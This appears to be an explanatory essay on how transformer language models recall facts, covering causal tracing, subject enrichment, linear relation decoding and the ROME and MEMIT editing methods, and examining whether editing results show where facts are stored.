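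Cells for countries have the same limitation. The Japan cell passed the suppression test, but suppressing it should impair recall of the yen as well as Tokyo, since the cell affects recall of any fact about Japan. It is an access point, in the sense used for patching experiments. Yona and colleagues also use that term, and describe the cells as giving access to factual circuits distributed elsewhere in the model. To change one fact about Obama, his wife's name, they added an entire vector to the stream at the Obama cell's layer instead of adjusting the cell. They used a search procedure to construct the vector, with a penalty for disturbing six other facts about him.

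## The steps by which a model recalls a fact

If an entity cell only helps to identify the subject of a text, other parts of the network have to retrieve the requested fact about that subject. Researchers have traced this process by intervening on the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a version of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. In their example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues show the prompt as seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The last token of the subject is therefore the fragment "le". The method uses three kinds of run:

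1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one vector, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

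With seven tokens and 48 layers, there are 336 vectors to restore in turn. The indirect effect of a vector is the probability it brings back:

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise).

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle", P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, with noise). Suppose this probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise, and 0.40 after restoring the vector at "le" in a middle layer. The total effect is then 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and that vector's indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

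Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. Restoring only the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. As expected, restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers.

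They then restored only the outputs of MLP layers or only those of attention layers. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by 1.6. Attention had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten layers of it raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points. Ten layers are about a fifth of the model, so this locates recall only to a broad region.

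Meng and colleagues then tested whether recall depends on the MLP layers at the last subject token. They restored a clean vector at that token but held its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Holding attention outputs fixed instead did not cause this change. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and tested this by using ROME to write new facts into a single layer.

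### What tracing leaves open

The size of an effect depends on the noise. If the noise in the example had only lowered "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.50, restoring a vector could hardly have raised it by more than 0.10. Meng and colleagues normally used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. When they reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effects became too small for the method to work well. Uniform noise, and noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings, gave smaller but usable effects. Also adding noise to the token after the subject barely changed the pattern. The region at the last subject token therefore doesn't depend on the exact noise used, but the figure of 8.7 points does. All these kinds of noise also create vectors that belong to no real token, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the subject.

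It is also unclear what the restored vector contains. GPT-2 XL processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "le" is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "opened in the year", and it can't be specific to the fact about Seattle. It may contain "Seattle" along with many other facts about the building, or it may only identify the building clearly enough for later layers to find the city. Restoring it would bring back the right answer in either case. The experiment with fixed MLP outputs does little to settle this, because the MLP layers might be retrieving "Seattle" or combining "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one landmark.

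Some individual cases also differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For one musician, no part of the name had a decisive effect, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing". A correct answer reached this way involves little or no recall of a fact about the person.

Restoring one component at a time can also miss components that act together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect often differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Their data concerned gender bias, so how often this happens in factual recall is still unknown.

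### Tracing in newer models

The original experiments found similar results in models from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To make models comparable, they divided each indirect effect by the total effect, which would give 0.35/0.55, or 64%, in the Space Needle example. They found the same region in the early to middle layers at the last subject token, and its effect again came mainly from MLP layers. When they grouped facts by the model's confidence in the answer, peak recovery there ranged from 65% to 86% in Llama and from 69% to 77% in Qwen.

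Park and Jo also traced two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The region was the same, but the peaks were only 17% to 31% in LLaDA-8B and 34% to 53% in Dream-7B. The peaks were still lower when Park and Jo compared facts that the models were equally confident about, so recall in these models seems to be spread over more layers and positions. In both kinds of model, the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but did not match it exactly.

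Evidence about the role of attention is less consistent. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 100 facts each in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. In Qwen2.5 models, and in versions of them that DeepSeek had trained further, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a large effect. They also restored a clean vector while keeping either the attention or the MLP output corrupted in the layers where its effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the indirect effect.

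| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

On this test, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in every model, including the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues suspected that information had taken other routes through attention, so they switched off the outputs of five consecutive layers. Switching off early attention then greatly reduced recall in the Qwen models, and Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store many facts in attention. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the last subject token needs attention to receive the rest of the name. Switching off attention there would damage recall even if the attention layers stored no facts. Park and Jo found that in Qwen the MLP layers contribute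 most and early attention contributes less, which fits both sets of measurements better.

Many recent models complicate the search further by replacing each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs of which only a few process any given token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether a single expert can account for the effect of restoring a whole layer. They restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, not at the subject, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to a wrong answer's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring layer 44 increased this difference by 0.90 on average. One expert in that layer accounted for 51% of the increase.

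Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, gave a different result. The expert that looked most promising in the first half of the data did worse on the second half than the other active expert, but the two active experts together did better than other pairs. Successfully restoring a layer therefore doesn't show that a single expert in it holds the fact. Even in Qwen3, restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

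### From the subject to the answer

Tracing can identify which positions matter, but it doesn't show how information moves between them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied that movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

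Attention first has to merge the subject's tokens. In the Space Needle prompt, "le" is the only subject token that can receive information from the whole name. Geva and colleagues describe three further steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", to the last token of the prompt.
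3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested when information reaches the last token of the prompt by blocking that token's attention to chosen positions over several neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest when the blocking was in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is".

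#### Enriching the subject

To study enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output table to the vector at the last subject token, as though the model had to predict the next word from it. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the share was only about 4% when they used the average of the subject's original token vectors instead, so most of these associations must come from later processing.

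Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token reduced the share of high-scoring tokens related to the subject by about 88% at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the MLP layers add information related to the subject, but the measure only counts related words. The high-scoring tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A word's high score therefore doesn't show which relation, if any, the model has recorded between it and the subject.

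#### Extracting the attribute

The evidence for extraction comes from attention outputs at the last token. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in the attention output of at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the top-ranked token from that vector.

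The attention heads may also store some factual knowledge. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already connected one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these connections were spread over 150 heads. The association between subject and answer may therefore lie partly in early MLP layers and partly in later attention heads, which makes a single location less likely.

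Applying the output table to a vector from an early layer gives only an approximate reading of what the vector contains. Blocking attention in some layers also doesn't remove information that earlier layers have already moved. For nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer's output favoured the answer, so the account describes the most common route and not every case.

The same broad outline appears when a question has several right answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used causal tracing on such questions and found that MLP layers mattered most in the early layers at the subject, while attention mattered most in the middle layers at the last token. The model also has to avoid repeating itself, and attention in the deeper layers promotes new answers and suppresses earlier ones.

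### Partial answers that add up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B than the three steps suggest. In those steps, attention appears to select only one of the subject's attributes. Google DeepMind had studied athletes in the same model. The final residual stream is the sum of all components' outputs, so the researchers could calculate how much each component directly adds to each token's logit. They could also divide an attention head's contribution among the tokens it attended to.

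Researchers found four kinds of contribution at the last token of the prompt. Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and promote its attributes, often including ones irrelevant to the prompt. For example, a head that extracts sports promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads attend mainly to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of capital cities. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers mostly promote possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one.

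For the prompt "Germany has capital city", the contributions from the subject might add 3 to the logits of "Berlin", "Rhine" and "BMW", while those from the relation might add 3 to the logits of "Berlin", "London" and "Rome". "Berlin" would then end up with 6 and each of the others with 3. If these five were the only tokens, either set of contributions alone would give "Berlin" a probability of 32%, and both together would give it 83%.

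A component can therefore promote "Berlin" without containing anything about Germany. Relation heads, for example, would also promote "Berlin" when the prompt asks for the capital of France. But the specific link between Germany and Berlin has to come from the information that subject heads and mixed heads extract from "Germany", because relation heads and MLP layers favour much the same cities for every country.

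Chughtai and colleagues wrote their dataset by hand and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. They briefly examined other models and found similar mechanisms, although preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Their method also measures only what a component adds directly to the logits. An early MLP layer that enriches "Germany" may add almost nothing directly, even if the answer depends on it.

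### One matrix for each relation

The route from an enriched subject to an answer passes through many layers, but its overall effect can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace it with the formula

o ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has one matrix W and one offset b, which are the same for every subject. The number β corrects for the fact that W alone underestimates how strongly o changes.

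Suppose a country's vector had only four entries, two that identify its capital and two that identify its currency. W would keep only the first two entries for the capital relation and only the last two for the currency relation. The offset would add what all answers to a relation have in common, for example that the next word is the name of a city when the relation is capital.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from eight examples per relation. For each example, they measured how small changes in s altered o, then averaged the results. They checked whether the formula gave the same first token as the full model for other subjects. Of their 47 relations, 26 were factual and the others concerned common sense, language and social bias. The relations covered more than 10,000 facts, but the researchers tested only those that the model got right.

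In 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched those answers more than 6% of the time. The formula failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. Even for relations where the formula worked, the result depended on the layer. For the sport a person plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then deteriorated sharply.

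*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to relations between forms of a word and reports 90% agreement with the model, with similar results across several languages and models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives evidence that linear encoding is more widespread than the 2023 experiments suggested. It describes linear probes that were trained on more examples per relation to predict the answer's vector in the model's output table, then tested on new subjects. The score was the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a right answer in second place counts as 0.5. In the best layer, the probes scored 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. Both scores are far above chance, but many right answers were still not ranked first.

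#### Testing whether the model uses the linear code

Like a probe, the formula could be accurate without the model using the same information, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran it backwards. GPT-J says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. Setting β to 1, they calculated the change in the vector for Miles Davis that should turn the answer into "guitar":

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

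where o is the final vector for the trumpet and o′ the one for the guitar. In practice they used an approximate inverse, because small errors in W can make the exact inverse unreliable. They added Δs to the subject's vector and let the model continue. Relations for which the formula predicted answers well also tended to be ones for which this intervention worked, with a correlation of 0.84 when they chose the settings that gave the strongest interventions. This is evidence that the model uses the linear code for those relations. However, the intervention changes only activations, not weights.

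#### What "simple" means here

The formula is simple in that one matrix can read many facts of the same kind. To get the capitals of France, Germany and Japan, the same matrix is applied to the vector that earlier layers have computed for each country. For relations where it works, the formula largely meets the demand that a fact be readable by a simple rule, but it doesn't give each fact its own location. The matrix is a summary of what many layers do, not a component of the model, although Chughtai and colleagues found single attention heads that perform similar linear readings.

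A model may not have a separate rule for every relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the matrix for one relation to the subjects of another. The results suggest that the matrices extract broad properties that recur across relations. For example, a matrix for the country where a building stands might also work for the country a dish comes from. The matrices also overlap so much that they can be compressed heavily while keeping most of their accuracy.

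#### Reading an answer the model doesn't give

Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to look for facts that do not appear in the model's output. They gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence again. The true answer ranked first in the model's output in 2% of 11,891 cases. When they applied the relation's formula at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. With prompts that instructed the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the true answer ranked first in 3% of the model's outputs and 63% of the formula's results.

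An auditor could therefore sometimes recover "London" from a model that answers "Oslo". But the auditor would have to choose the relation in advance and have a matrix that works for it, so the method would be of little use for finding out who GPT-J represents as a company's chief executive.

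## Changing a stored fact, and what success shows

The intervention that gave Miles Davis a guitar lasted for only one run. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes a lasting change by altering weights, and Meng and colleagues developed it mainly to test whether middle MLP layers store facts. If changing one such layer makes a model treat the Eiffel Tower as a building in Rome, it is natural to infer that the layer used to hold the fact that the tower is in Paris. The inference has three premises:

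1. A small change to the weights in one place makes the model give the new answer.
2. The change alters the fact itself, not just the response to one sentence, and leaves other facts alone.
3. A similar change would have failed in a place that didn't hold the fact.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

ROME changes the matrix W that turns the activations of a layer's neurons into the layer's output. In ROME, the list of these activations is the key k and the output is the value v, so v = Wk. Geva and colleagues used "key" and "value" differently, for the weights of a single neuron.

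Meng and colleagues assume that training has fitted W to a large number of such pairs, so that it minimises the total squared difference between Wk and v. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, the best W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must turn one new key k\* into exactly v\*. The standard way to minimise something under such a constraint adds one term to the equation:

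ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the original equation, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator is the difference between the layer's current output for the subject and the desired output. The change to W is "rank one", meaning that every row of it is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The keys from the original training aren't available, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

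To get k\*, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. To get v\*, it searches for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. ROME never looks for the old answer, "Paris", in the layer.

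Suppose a layer has two neurons, one active for landmarks in Paris and one for iron towers, and outputs only a score for Paris and a score for Rome. With activations n₁ and n₂, the original weights give

Paris = 4n₁, Rome = 0.

The Eiffel Tower activates both neurons, so k\* = (1, 1) and the current output is (4, 0). The desired output v\* is (0, 4). If the first neuron fires alone four times in the sample text and the second fires alone once, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), its product with k\* is 1.25, and Λ = (−4, 4)/1.25 = (−3.2, 3.2). The edited weights give

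Paris = 3.2n₁ − 3.2n₂, Rome = 0.8n₁ + 3.2n₂.

The Eiffel Tower now scores 0 for Paris and 4 for Rome. The Louvre, which activates only the first neuron, scores 3.2 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome, so its highest score is still for Paris. If we had ignored C and treated both neurons alike, the Louvre would have scored 2 for each city. Using C prevents this tie by shifting most of the change to the neuron that other text activates less. But an iron tower elsewhere, with activations (0, 1), now scores −3.2 for Paris and 3.2 for Rome, so the edit has spread to it. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so two subjects can overlap much less than they do here.

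### Scores on CounterFact

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each comes with two paraphrased prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original object is the right answer. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should not change where it places other Paris landmarks.

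Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same percentage for the paraphrases. Specificity is the percentage of neighbouring prompts for which the true object is still more probable than the new one. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
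|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network computes the changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures, scoring 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 in GPT-J. Editing knowledge neurons did little better than making no edit, which is further evidence against the claim that those few neurons store the fact.

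These scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as successful even if the model's top answer is neither of them. The size of the gap between the two answers' probabilities is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the original prompts and 62.7 for the paraphrases, so the edit also affected paraphrases, but less strongly.

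Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it, and treat generalisation and specificity together as signs of knowing. Some of their examples go well beyond paraphrase. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave Rome as the destination when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not change its description of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom it had already wrongly called an astronomer.

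They also ran ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing effects were strongest. When they edited late attention layers instead, the model could repeat the new sentence but failed on paraphrases. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

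### Thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It drops the requirement that each new key produce exactly its new value, and instead minimises the total error over old and new pairs together. The change to a layer's matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

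where K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the gaps between current and desired outputs, and C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ equal to C, this formula closes only five ninths of the gap. The Eiffel Tower would score about 1.8 for Paris and 2.2 for Rome.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for specificity, which was 83.5 before editing. ROME's performance had started to decline by 32 edits, and after 10,000 edits applied in sequence it scored about 50 on all three measures.

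MEMIT inserts its facts in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead examines edits made to GPT-J one after another, with ROME or MEMIT. Under both methods, the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily. The model also lost some of the earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

Both methods also change a fact in only one direction, as the edit to Canada's capital showed, so the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

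These results show that small weight changes can produce new answers. But a successful edit alone can't show how many layers held the original fact, because ROME can write a fact into one layer and MEMIT can write the same fact across six.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. If edits succeed because they reach the place that holds a fact, the match should also appear fact by fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They then used ROME to edit the fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

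(P after − P before) / (1 − P before),

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95/0.98, or about 97%.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, tracing effects peaked well outside the layers that editing methods use, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

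The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Most of what the layer explains must come from the poor results at the last layer, since edits worked almost equally well at the others.

Scores this close to the maximum vary little, so the weak correlation at layer 6 is weaker evidence than it seems. Paraphrase scores are a better test. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but adding the tracing effect explained just 2.4 percentage points more. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with ablation in place of tracing. Tracing was no more predictive for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

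#### Attempts to restore the link

Tracing measures how a model recovers a true answer, while the usual editing task inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch hid a real connection, so they tried four other tasks. They tested each task with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of further training that limited how much the weights could change, one on a single layer and the other on five. The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, from adding tracing results with any of the four methods.

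| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer even likelier | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

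The link was strongest for fact forcing, which resembles tracing most closely because it uses the same noisy prompt and target. Even there, an engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect to need a fact's location to delete it.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

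Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one layer can outweigh others without changing them. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 10 to the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome". If an edit at layer 6 adds 15 to the score of "Rome", the model answers "Rome", even though the later layers still add 10 to "Paris". ROME's search for v\* makes this outcome more likely, because it adjusts the vector until the new answer scores highest, whatever the other layers add.

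Hase and colleagues propose one such explanation, that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to do so. They point out that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones and a transformer's layers can't be freely rearranged. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way, in which an intervention activates a "dormant" pathway. Suppose a component has two activations. The first differs between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second could push the answer towards "Paris" but is zero for both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum.

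An experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which means replacing only the part of the Colosseum's activations that lies along it. The Eiffel Tower's activations have a component of 1/√2 in this direction and the Colosseum's have −1/√2, so the difference is √2. The patched activations are

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second activation has gone from 0 to 1, and the model may now answer "Paris" for the Colosseum. The direction looks as if it stores the city, but the patch took the city from an activation that doesn't affect the output and used it to switch on one that had been inactive. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along a single direction correspond approximately to rank-one edits. ROME can therefore succeed in this way whether or not the edited weights hold the fact, though this doesn't show that every ROME edit does.

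#### Random places can work as well

To infer a location from an edit, researchers must at least show that the same edit fails elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even this comparison can mislead. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true from false answers, then added a vector to each head's output to make the model more truthful. This worked far better than the same procedure on 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

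They then improved the edits by training small weight changes to favour truthful answers, instead of calculating vectors from average activations. They limited these changes to the selected heads. Training the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but training random sets often did too. When they tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five worked as well alone as training all the heads, and none of these five had scored highly with the probe.

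Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so this experiment can't show where a model stores the Paris fact. But it shows why the value of a comparison with random components depends on how well those components are edited. The same doubt applies to the comparison with random neurons in the BERT experiments.

These findings and the results from GPT-J undermine the premise that an edit would fail in a place that didn't hold the fact. To support a claim about storage, an experimenter would have to show that edits work better at that location than at reasonable alternatives, or that the location is necessary for the original answer.

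### Ripple effects

An edit could still change what a model believes, wherever the model stores the original fact. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that it was in Italy, but would not change their mind about its height. CounterFact tests only part of such a change, because its paraphrases restate the edited fact and its neighbouring prompts are about other subjects.

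Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They asked several kinds of question about each edit, and counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after edits to GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups. The examples assume an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

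| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combining the edit with a fact about its object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

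Models did much better when a question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. A final test checked whether existing siblings remained in the model's answers after the edit. The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across all six tests, depending on the model and the group of facts.

Cohen and colleagues also put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, to test whether the models could work out the consequences at all. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. LLaMA could evidently use a new fact to answer many of the questions, but it did so much less often when the fact came from a change to its weights.

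The failures don't usually mean that the old fact survived. In a sample of 200 errors after ROME edits, LLaMA gave the original answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45%, for example by calling the answer a mystery, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%.

Poor results on logical consequences are at most weak evidence against localisation. A model may store the fact that Prince has a certain sibling separately from the fact that the sibling has Prince as a brother. A perfect edit to one would then leave the other unchanged, and the model's beliefs would be inconsistent. However, failures of relation specificity are direct evidence that the edit damages other facts. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered fewer than four in ten questions about unrelated properties of the subject. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

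The way ROME works explains this damage. The key k\* represents the subject but not what the prompt will ask about it, so the new value v\* replaces the layer's output for every question about that subject. If the layer previously helped the model recall Prince's mother, profession, and siblings, the edit can disturb all three. The penalty in the search for v\* protects only what the model predicts after "Prince is a".

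Editing therefore only partly meets the requirement that a fact can be changed on its own. ROME's CounterFact scores show that it mostly preserves the same relation for other subjects, but it often damages other facts about the edited subject. Popular subjects seem harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because a popular subject has many related facts that would also need to change.

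### Editing as an access point

Defenders of localised editing can drop the claim about where a fact is stored and argue only that the MLP layers at the subject's last token are a usable place to edit it, even if the fact is spread over other parts of the network. The evidence is that edits work better at that token than at others, and that changes to MLP layers generalise better than changes to late attention layers. Hase and colleagues accept this. They think that tracing reveals where activations carry information about a fact, and that the best place to intervene is a separate question.

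Some of these results are consistent with the original hypothesis. Meng and colleagues conjectured that middle MLP layers are interchangeable, and if so, edits should succeed at many of them. But then a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that the model originally stored it there. In GPT-J, edits also succeeded well beyond the middle layers.

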